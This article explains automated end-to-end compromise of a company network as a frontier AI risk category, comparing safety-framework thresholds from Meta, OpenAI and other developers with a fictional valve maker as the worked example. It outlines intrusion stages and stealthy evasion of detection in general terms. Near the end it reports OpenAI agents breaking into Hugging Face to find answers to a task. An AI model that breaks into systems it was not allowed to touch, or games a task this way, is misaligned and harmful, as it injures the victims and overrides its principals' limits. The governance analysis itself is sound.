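# Automated compromise of corporate-scale environments as a frontier AI risk category

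## Corporate networks, intrusions and developers' safety frameworks

Automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment is an intrusion in which an AI system, with little or no human help, breaks into an organisation's whole computer network and achieves the attack's goal, such as a ransom payment or the theft of key data. Several developers of advanced AI models treat the ability to do this as a severe risk, and their published safety policies tie it to extra safeguards. Meta listed it among the catastrophic outcomes in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The category draws on network security for its ideas of what a well-defended company looks like and what a complete intrusion involves, and on AI governance for the idea that a model's abilities can oblige its developer to act.

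### An example company

Norcote is a fictional manufacturer of industrial valves. It has about 2,000 staff at a head office, two factories and a warehouse, who use about 2,300 laptops and desktops. It also uses 200 servers to store shared files, run payroll and accounts, and schedule the production lines. Some are in a locked room at head office, and Norcote rents the rest from a cloud provider.

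A central login system controls access to all of this. Each employee has one account, which gives access to email, files and business software based on their job. A few administrators have accounts that can change almost anything, including other people's accounts, so whoever controls the login system controls most of the company. Every night Norcote copies its servers' data to separate backup storage, from which it could rebuild after a fire or an attack. The five-person security team works office hours, and an outside firm watches for alarms at night.

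MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Its section on enterprise networks covers Windows, macOS and Linux computers, office software, login providers, cloud services and network devices. An intruder who wants to compromise a whole company has to deal with most of these systems, which is a large part of what separates a corporate-scale environment from a single machine.

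Norcote follows the standard security advice. Patching means installing the fixes that software makers issue for flaws in their products. Multi-factor login requires proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. Network segmentation divides the network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that a laptop in the sales office cannot reach the machines that run a factory. Intrusion detection software monitors computers and network traffic and raises an alarm when activity resembles an attack. A company that does all of this consistently is "best-practice protected". Consistency is hard because one forgotten server, or one account left active after its owner's job ended, can undo much of this protection.

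Patching is also limited because Norcote can patch only the vulnerabilities for which a patch exists. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its owner does not want, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that those who must fix it do not yet know of, so even a fully patched network has no patch for it. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, includes flaws in hardware and in firmware, the software built into devices. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists several meanings in use. An exploit may count as zero-day because it appears before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an "n-day", as TechTarget's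 *zero-day vulnerability* explains, and the outcome then depends on whether Norcote patches before an attacker arrives.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, often called a kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to map that chain and look for the bottlenecks where AI assistance would help an attacker most. MITRE's ATT&CK framework now divides attackers' aims in enterprise networks into 15 categories, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), after the category for evading defences was split in two in April 2026. Five broader stages are enough to follow an attack on Norcote.

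An intrusion begins with first entry, when the attacker gets control of one employee's account or one machine. This access may not last. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, points out that a changed password can end it. This stage has needed people who could study a target, judge which of its many accounts and machines was the weakest, and try something else when the first attempt failed, preferably without alerting anyone.

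An ordinary Norcote account opens one person's email and some shared folders. CISA explains that attackers can often explore a network with this kind of access but need higher privileges to achieve their aims. To gain those privileges, the attacker must next find a weakness in how this particular company has set up its systems, and general instructions seldom fit. A novice following instructions usually can't work out why a step failed, as an expert could, and a clumsy attempt may crash a machine or set off an alarm.

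The attacker then moves from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. At Norcote, the attacker might go from a warehouse laptop to a file server, and from there towards the login system. Segmentation is meant to obstruct this movement. The attacker doesn't know the network's layout in advance, and has to work out and keep track of which accounts work on which machines and what each machine can reach. Much of the skill is patience, record-keeping and judging which leads to drop.

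Finding and extracting data takes a different sort of knowledge. Norcote's servers hold millions of files, but only a few, such as the valve designs and customer contracts, would hurt the company if they leaked. The attacker must understand the business well enough to recognise these files, then get them out without the transfer revealing the operation.

The last stage depends on the attacker's goal. An extortionist makes Norcote's files unusable and demands money, but the threat is much weaker if the backups survive. A saboteur might prefer to alter records or processes, and CISA notes that a business can appear to run normally after such tampering. Both kinds of attacker have needed someone who knows which systems the company cannot do without, and extortionists have also needed a negotiator.

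Real intrusions are less orderly than this. An attacker may gain privileges, move, lose access and start again from another machine, and has to stay hidden throughout. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of the five stages, independently of the others, and gets one try at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Further tries improve those odds, but each failure gives Norcote's security team another chance to notice. Competence at a single stage is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can carry an intrusion through every stage, known as an end-to-end compromise. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the critical bottleneck can lie at any point in the chain, so help with first entry does little for a group that already gets in easily but then cannot find its way through the network.

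### Chatbots and agents

AI can advise a person carrying out this process or carry it out itself. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. In a chatbot, a person reads the reply and decides what to do with it. Someone attacking Norcote with a chatbot's help would describe what was on the screen, ask what to try next, do it by hand and report the result. The model contributes knowledge, but the person still does the typing, remembers what has happened and decides when to stop, so the attack goes no faster than that person can work.

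An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. Ordinary software around the model gives it a goal and tools, such as a command line and a web browser. The model writes an action, the software executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next action. This loop can run for hundreds of steps with nobody watching. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes agent systems as those that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting real-world systems. To steal Norcote's designs, an agent would have to diagnose problems, keep records and choose between leads itself, work that people did in the stages above.

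Carrying out an attack requires abilities separate from knowledge of computer security. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, distinguished AI that assists with steps of an attack from AI that executes one. It described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation, or failed to recover from simple errors without human help. These observations predate the network tests of spring 2026. A chatbot with the same faults could still be a useful adviser, because its user would notice and correct the errors.

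It is not obvious whether to call an attack automated if a person chooses the target and approves the riskier actions while an agent does everything else. Still, the distinction between human-assisted and fully autonomous attacks matters for scale. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the expertise and availability of operators limit human-assisted attacks, whereas fully autonomous systems could work around the clock on many targets at once. It reports that developers' cyber thresholds mostly follow this distinction, covering either significant help to people with limited expertise or attacks that an AI system carries out from end to end by itself.

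### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These policies cover "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced existing ones. Most of these developers already had broader risk policies for everyday harms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers created frameworks because conventional risk management might not be adequate for some of the gravest, large-scale risks, which called for extra scrutiny.

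*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the idea of developers' safety frameworks to METR's own work in 2023. The AI developer Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The idea spread through an international agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.

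In the commitments that AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep risk below the threshold, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

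Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires specified action. A developer starts from a threat scenario, a described path by which someone could use a model to do catastrophic harm. One example is a criminal group using an agent to attack companies like Norcote. The developer sets the threshold at the abilities a model would need for the scenario to become realistic. It then tests its models, often on a simulated network for cyber capabilities, and tries to bring out their full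 ability, because a less thorough test could miss a capability that a determined attacker would find.

When a model reaches the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards, mainly of two kinds. Some restrict what users can get the model to do, for example by blocking requests or limiting who has access. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run it without any restrictions. A framework can also have several levels with different requirements. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

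Developers could have chosen other kinds of threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report compares. A threshold based on training compute is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold sets the likelihood or severity of harm that a company will not accept, which is closest to what people care about but hardest to estimate. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a specified harmful event, so it depends on finding scenarios realistic enough to test. Capability thresholds are a compromise and have become the most common kind for cyber risk, though the Forum concedes that it remains difficult to choose tests that track real danger. A model can pass a test of hacking skill and still fail against Norcote, or the reverse.

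These documents now have some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR cites, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

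Companies still largely decide what their frameworks contain, and they revise them often. METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's policy moving from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 has followed. The policies also don't bind companies very tightly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

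## What counts as automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment

The category takes its name from Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which listed the "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice protected corporate-scale environment" under the label "Cyber 1" (Meta, 2025). It gave full patching and multi-factor login as examples of best practice. In the entry's threat scenario, an AI system automates the whole operation against a fully patched company with state-of-the-art security. The system gets in, finds sensitive data, gains privileges, moves laterally and takes the data out, then demands a ransom or steals the company's most important intellectual property wholesale. The operation costs far less than equivalent services on the black market, takes only a short time, or both.

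The definition has five elements: the attack is automated, it runs end to end, the victim follows best practice, the victim is a whole company, and the attack is far cheaper or faster than hiring criminals. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this wording in April 2026, but the 2025 version is still the most exact statement of the category and is useful for comparison with other developers' thresholds.

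OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to this category. It sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

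Because of these alternatives, a High or Critical rating doesn't by itself show that a model can compromise a company like Norcote. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and rated it Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, explained the rating entirely in terms of finding unknown vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, which is different from getting through a company's network. That explanation matches the 2025 wording, which OpenAI was apparently still using even though it had promised that August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise the framework.

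### Automated

Meta's 2025 scenario required "complete end to end automation". A person could choose Norcote as the victim and state the goal, and the agent would do everything after that. OpenAI's Critical threshold similarly describes a model that receives only a high-level goal.

The High threshold is looser because OpenAI's sentence introduces automation with the word "including", which makes it only one example of how a model might remove a bottleneck. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that High requires automation, although AI might hugely strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. The word "including" answers part of that objection. The critique also called the threshold vague, which is harder to rebut because OpenAI does not name the bottlenecks.

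Other developers set their thresholds by uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's performance over what they could do without it. In the wording that METR compiled in December 2025, a model reaches Microsoft's High level if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Neither threshold depends on automation, so a chatbot might cross Microsoft's even if its user typed every command by hand.

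Amazon's threshold combines the two approaches. A model meets it if it enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, to discover new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The help must also go beyond what public research and tools already offer.

California's Senate Bill 53 emphasizes autonomy more than most of the companies do. As METR quotes it, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of property damage. The European Union's Code of Practice is broader, covering models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that coached a human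 attacker, which California's wording on cyberattacks would exclude.

### End-to-end

Meta's 2025 wording requires an end-to-end attack, meaning one that reaches a goal. If an agent gains control of Norcote's central login system and then stops, without stealing anything or demanding money, the attack is incomplete. Norcote would still be at risk, because a person could take over and do the rest. The requirement is still useful for judging what a model can do, since picking out the valve designs takes a different skill from seizing accounts. Meta also asked for "comprehensive theft" of critical intellectual property, so a few stray documents would not be enough.

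OpenAI uses "end-to-end" at both its High and Critical levels and separates them by novelty. High concerns a greater volume of existing kinds of attack, while Critical concerns new methods, which OpenAI considers the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. An agent that stole all of Norcote's designs using only known methods could therefore meet the High threshold but not the Critical one, however complete its work was. Meta's Cyber 1 did not require novelty. In 2025, Meta would have assigned the same agent to its own top level, also called "critical", if the attack could not have happened without the model and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

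Several thresholds cover only part of an intrusion. Amazon's covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which may get an attacker into Norcote or help with a later stage, but it does not require lateral movement or a completed theft. Microsoft gives new zero-day exploit chains and complex malicious software as examples of what its High level covers. The xAI policy that METR quotes comes closer to describing a sequence of steps. It cites outside tests on realistic tasks that required a model to identify many exploits and chain them together. The testers had found that xAI's models at the time performed below the level of a human professional. However, xAI was reporting a test result rather than setting a threshold, and it was still trying to identify which steps of an attack it could usefully block.

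### Best-practice protected

Norcote has patched systems, multi-factor login, segmentation and intrusion detection, which makes it the kind of victim Meta had in mind in 2025. Requiring the victim to be this well defended excludes attacks that succeed only because of negligence. An attack can still qualify without a zero-day, because a fully patched company can have a badly configured system or an employee who gives away access.

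Hardening a system means removing its security weaknesses. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones, but the framework defines neither term. Norcote would probably qualify as reasonably hardened. It is doubtful that it meets the stronger standard, because OpenAI illustrates the danger at Critical with military and industrial systems and its own infrastructure. That would place Meta's best-practice company somewhere between the two standards, though no published scale ranks them. Microsoft also uses "hardened targets" at its Critical level, for cases where a model enables well-resourced experts to develop and carry out effective new strategies.

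Other companies use definitions that don't depend on the victim's defences. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, covers powerful automated operations against "unsecured or secured targets" if they could do critical damage. This avoids arguments over whether a victim was careful enough. Unlike Meta's 2025 definition, it also includes an agent that can break into only badly run companies. Such an agent could do a great deal of harm if there are enough of these companies.

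### Corporate-scale

Meta gave no minimum number of computers or employees, but its later description of tests helps clarify the phrase. Meta contrasts a simple challenge, with one target, few defences and no lateral movement, with a multi-stage attack on a network of many machines. By this standard, breaking into a laptop in Norcote's warehouse is an intrusion into one machine. It becomes a corporate-scale compromise if the attacker then moves through the network and reaches something the whole company depends on.

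OpenAI refers to "targets" and "systems", which could mean a company or a single server. Most of the other developers measure scale by consequences. Microsoft's wording includes attacks on critical infrastructure, and xAI discussed the subject only under the heading of critical infrastructure. Norcote makes valves, and few people outside the company would notice if a thief copied its designs. The theft would have met Meta's 2025 definition, but it does not fit well with thresholds based on destruction.

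A single automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment also falls short of OpenAI's idea of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A manufacturer with 2,000 employees could hardly lose that much, so the High threshold only makes sense if the attack can be repeated against many companies, which is why it refers to "scaling". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, uses almost the same words for its cyber tiers but applies them to a much lower level of harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in property losses.

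### Cheaper or faster than hired criminals

A person who wants to rob Norcote today can pay criminals to do it. Meta's 2025 scenario therefore compared the AI system with "services on black market". If an agent could compromise Norcote only at the price a skilled gang charges, it would have automated the gang's work without making the attack affordable to anyone new. Speed could matter even if the price didn't fall, since an expensive attack that takes an afternoon gives defenders less time to respond than a cheap one that takes two months.

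Meta didn't say how much cheaper or how short a time. Magic, an AI coding company, gave figures in the policy that METR quotes. One of its conditions is at least a tenfold drop in what a malicious expert must spend to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Another is a substantial chance that a talented computer science undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. A tester could check a model against these figures, which is hard to do with "significantly less", but the figures look arbitrary and concern infrastructure more than companies like Norcote.

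Price comparisons also depend on which expenses are counted. An agent's computing bill is only part of the total. Failed attempts cost money, and a ransom operation may still need people to negotiate and collect the payment.

### The thresholds side by side

Unlike the other large developers, Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was current when METR made its compilation in December 2025. Instead, it listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. It described this capability as an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and its examples included extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary if the same abilities were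 useful for defence. In the meantime, it promised to test its models and consult experts. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so that version doesn't show whether later ones set a threshold.

Google DeepMind has also updated its framework since the version METR quotes, releasing version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The update adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains alongside the existing critical ones, according to a note added to the announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Because the "severe scale" threshold is open-ended, whether a model meets it depends a good deal on that judgement.

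By METR's count, three of the twelve companies with published frameworks had set no capability thresholds. NVIDIA listed cyber offence among its potential risks and Cohere listed malicious software, while the Korean company Naver gave biochemical weapons as its example of misuse. The table covers the other companies.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Is automated compromise of a whole company required? |
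|---|---|---|
| Meta, Cyber 1, February 2025 | Automate the whole compromise of a best-practice protected company, far more cheaply or quickly than criminals for hire | Yes |
| Meta, Cyber 1, April 2026 | Contribute substantially to a compromise that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | No |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them end to end against reasonably hardened targets | No, but it is one route |
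| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a goal alone | No, but a novel attack of this kind is one route |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No threshold; cyber operations under investigation | Not applicable |
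| Microsoft, High | Give people of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give low-skilled people meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable experts to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets | No |
| Amazon, critical threshold | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | No |
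| xAI | No cyber threshold; comparison with human professionals | Not applicable |
| Magic | Make real attacks far cheaper for experts, or possible for a well-funded undergraduate | No |
| G42 | Automate powerful attacks that could do critical damage, whether or not the target is secured | No |

Only Meta's 2025 wording made automated compromise of a well-defended company a condition in its own right. Elsewhere, it is one of several ways to reach a threshold, or strong evidence that a model has reached one.

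### What Meta changed in April 2026

Cyber 1 now refers to AI that substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, "a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". The outcome used to be a type of break-in, regardless of its consequences, but is now a type of damage that a break-in can cause. Neither "automated" nor "corporate-scale" appears in the new outcome or its threat scenario, although Meta keeps both ideas in its examples of relevant capabilities and tests.

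The requirement for serious harm narrows the category. If an agent quietly copied Norcote's valve designs and no competitor ever used them, the attack would have met the 2025 wording but might well fail the new one. But Meta sets no figure for "significant financial loss". A loss that ruined Norcote would be trivial to a large bank, and Meta does not specify whether to judge the loss against the victim's size or the whole economy.

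Most of the other changes widen the category. The victim no longer has to have state-of-the-art protection, only security practices "typical for that class of environment". A factory with old equipment and slow patching now qualifies if most factories are like that. The environment can also be something other than a company's network, such as a hospital's or a water utility's. And the scenario covers an AI system that "substantially contributes" to the compromise, so people may do much of the work.

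Meta also loosened how closely its risk levels tie a model to an attack. The 2025 framework reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta took to mean that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this standard was very hard to meet once a competitor had released an equally capable model, because an attacker could use that one instead. The main standard is now whether a model could substantially contribute, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Unique enabling is still one of two routes to the critical level, for cases where Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release, but the definition of unique enabling no longer mentions a particular model.

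This change is smaller at the high level than at the critical one. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was already high-risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it outright. But that scenario was the complete automation of an attack on a well-defended company, and the scenario is now much easier to satisfy.

Meta has also dropped the comparison with the black market. It now asks whether an attack takes much less money or time than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Meta probably means to compare today's attackers with attackers who have no advanced AI at all. In that case, powerful models from other companies do not raise the baseline, and a new model can't escape scrutiny just because criminals already have an equivalent. This reading is not certain, because the glossary defines Frontier AI as models that Meta itself is developing. But the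 framework's general test for whether a risk is new refers to a world without "general-purpose AI", which supports the broader reading.

The emphasis on stealth, however, narrows what counts. Meta's example capabilities now include intrusions into hardened networks "without triggering detections", and its example of a result that would justify a high rating is a completed attack on a corporate-scale test network that sets off no alerts. A model that helped mediocre criminals compromise ordinary companies could fit the new outcome but fail that test if the attacks set off alerts and needed a lot of human effort. Meta partly covers this gap by also testing whether a model can automate any single step that currently limits attackers.

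Overall, the new category is much broader and has a different subject. It covers most AI-assisted attacks that do serious damage, and automated compromise of a well-defended company is the most demanding case within it. Meta has not published its reasons for the change. In the change log, Meta explains that "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" but does not mention the rewritten cyber outcomes.

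### Zero-days, fraud and advice

Meta lists two other cyber outcomes. One, Cyber 2, is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. The vulnerabilities must be hard enough to find that a team of human experts would take a month or more, on average. The 2025 version also required that the software follow security best practice and that the attack come before defenders could find and patch the flaw. The 2026 version drops both conditions and adds the same requirement of casualties or financial loss as Cyber 1.

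The skills overlap with those of Cyber 1, but a model can have one set without the other. A model might find a serious flaw in software that Norcote uses but be unable to get from the first compromised machine to the valve designs. Another might compromise Norcote without discovering any new flaw, by exploiting a careless administrator and a badly configured file server. The consequences also spread differently. One zero-day in popular software exposes every organisation that runs it, whereas an attacker who compromises Norcote has to repeat the work, with variations, at the next company.

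Cyber 3 covers large-scale fraud, such as scams in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust. The 2025 scenario required AI to automate whole scams, from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than black-market prices. In 2026 Meta added extortion and began counting scams that AI only partly automates. These crimes target people's trust and bank accounts. If a fraudster tricks a Norcote accountant into paying a false invoice, the company loses money but its network may be untouched. But if the same trick gives an attacker the accountant's login and the attacker goes on to steal the designs, it was the first stage of a network compromise.

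Extortion can now fall under either Cyber 1 or Cyber 3. Demanding money from Norcote after seizing its files belongs with Cyber 1, where ransom is a named goal, while sending threatening messages to thousands of individuals without any intrusion belongs with Cyber 3.

Advice to a human attacker is the hardest of these to separate, because a model can give anything from a definition to a full plan. OpenAI places material technical help with known methods in the lowest of its three tiers, and reserves the second for models that remove bottlenecks and give substantial uplift to small organisations. Meta's 2025 wording excluded advice alone from Cyber 1 because the person was still carrying out the attack, but advice can now contribute to Cyber 1 if it is a material factor in a sufficiently damaging attack. Microsoft and Google DeepMind never excluded advice. The narrower question of automated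 compromise depends on whether the model or the human carries the operation forward. The model is an adviser if the intrusion stops when the attacker stops reading its output.

### Hard cases at Norcote

Suppose that an agent plans and carries out the whole theft of the valve designs, but pauses three times for a person to approve an action. Read literally, "complete end to end automation" excludes this attack. A better test is what the approvals contributed. If the person said yes each time without understanding the request, the attack would have gone the same way without the approvals, so it was in effect fully automated. If the person rejected a plan that would have crashed the server and suggested a better one, human skill contributed to the success. The same distinction probably decides the case under California's law, which refers to "meaningful" oversight. OpenAI's Critical threshold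 is stricter, because the model must need nothing beyond the goal. Meta's current wording covers the attack in both cases if the loss is large enough.

Suppose Norcote forgot one old server, which has gone unpatched for two years. Meta's 2025 definition seems to exclude the company because it is no longer fully patched, but few companies with 200 servers avoid every such lapse, so a definition this strict would cover hardly any real victims. If the agent got in through some other weakness and never touched the old server, the lapse has no bearing on what the agent can do. If the server was its only way in, the attack shows that the agent can exploit a common mistake, which is less than the 2025 wording requires. Meta's 2026 wording would count the attack if such lapses are typical of manufacturers, and Norcote could still pass as "reasonably hardened" under OpenAI's High threshold.

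It is unclear how reliably an agent must succeed to count, and whether one success in ten attempts is enough. Meta's 2025 example of a capability behind Cyber 1 was solving complex hacking puzzles "reliably" at a professional's level, but Meta set no success rate for compromising a company. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This quantity is called pass@10, and Meta now uses it in testing. Against Norcote alone, it may overstate the agent's chances, because the security team could close the way in after an early failure. A criminal willing to attack any company has better odds, since trying 100 similar companies once each would produce ten compromises on average.

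Low reliability also raises the average cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, that average is *c*/*p*. An attempt that costs $500 and works one time in ten therefore costs $5,000 per compromised company, which is the figure to compare with black-market prices. On this view, the agent meets the definition if it is still far cheaper than hired criminals when the cost of failed attempts is included. OpenAI may be stricter about the attack itself, because it mentions "consistency in operations" among its examples for the tier that corresponds to High.

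Alarms also complicate the definition. Suppose the agent enters at two in the morning and copies the designs within forty minutes, while the intrusion detection software raises a dozen alerts. The outside firm calls Norcote's head of security, but the files have been copied by the time he logs on. The attack was end-to-end because it reached its goal, and Meta's 2025 text did not require secrecy. OpenAI expressly includes this kind of attack, listing "short-running aggressive" campaigns alongside long, stealthy ones. Yet the agent would fail Meta's illustrative test for a high rating, which permits no alerts. It makes more sense to ask whether the defenders could have stopped the attack in the time they had. If the firm had cut off the server after ten minutes, the agent would have achieved nothing, and an experiment in which nobody responds to the alerts cannot show which outcome would have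 occurred.

In the last case, nobody intends an attack. A purchasing manager at another company asks an agent to compare valve prices, and the agent breaks into Norcote to get the confidential price list. Something similar has happened in reality. The Insider describes OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in search of answers to a task. Meta's 2025 scenarios were about what "threat actors" might do with a model, so they did not clearly cover an attack that nobody wanted. The 2026 wording refers to an AI system and does not require a malicious user. OpenAI's thresholds cover both what a model can help someone do and what it can do on its own. Its *Preparedness Framework* separately lists "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level attack. OpenAI treats this as a research topic and has set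 no threshold for it.

An attack should count even if nobody asked the agent to carry it out, because the agent needs the same abilities to rob Norcote either way. But a test in which researchers tell a model to attack a network measures only whether it can, and the purchasing manager also needs to know whether it would attack unasked.

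## Why developers rate this capability among the most dangerous

A safety framework covers only a few of the harms that AI might cause, so a developer needs a rule for choosing them. In 2025 Meta published four criteria, all of which a risk has to satisfy:

- Plausible: there is a causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the effects are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
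- Net new: existing tools and resources cannot produce the outcome "as described", meaning at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI adopted almost the same list ten weeks later and credited Meta's framework in a footnote. It replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", for which it gave figures, and added a fifth criterion. The risk must be "measurable", meaning that tests that closely track the potential for severe harm exist or that OpenAI can build them. Both companies handle risks that fail a criterion separately. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic, and Meta now leaves harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly repair, to its other safety processes.

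The criteria determine which risks are included but don't rank them. Meta went further in 2025 and called cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons the most urgent catastrophic outcomes. The opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) similarly group AI-enabled hacking with biological attacks and loss of control. A single theft of Norcote's valve designs would seem too minor for that list, so the argument for including the capability depends on how often an attacker could repeat the theft and what else they could attack with the same abilities.

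### Plausible and measurable

Human criminals already carry out every stage of the attack that Meta described. Testers can simulate the attack on an imitation company network without harming anyone. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers look for worst cases among past cyberattacks, such as NotPetya in 2017 and the Morris Worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet in 1988.

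OpenAI's assessments of its own models have made the capability look more plausible over time. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach its High level. Its models could work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks, which rely on many attempts, more feasible. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra met the Critical threshold. As with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI explained the rating in terms of unknown flaws, so the rating is weak evidence that the model could compromise a whole company.

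The pathway to catastrophe is less clear after the break-in. Meta conceded in 2025 that its threat scenarios covered only an essential part of that pathway, and that a model able to complete one might still face other barriers. An agent's ability to rob Norcote does not show whether such thefts could ever amount to a catastrophe. The general answer in OpenAI's framework is that developers may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. That reasoning alone would justify listing almost any risk, but it is stronger here because the route is familiar up to the theft. The remaining uncertainty is largely about how many thefts there could be and how much each would cost.

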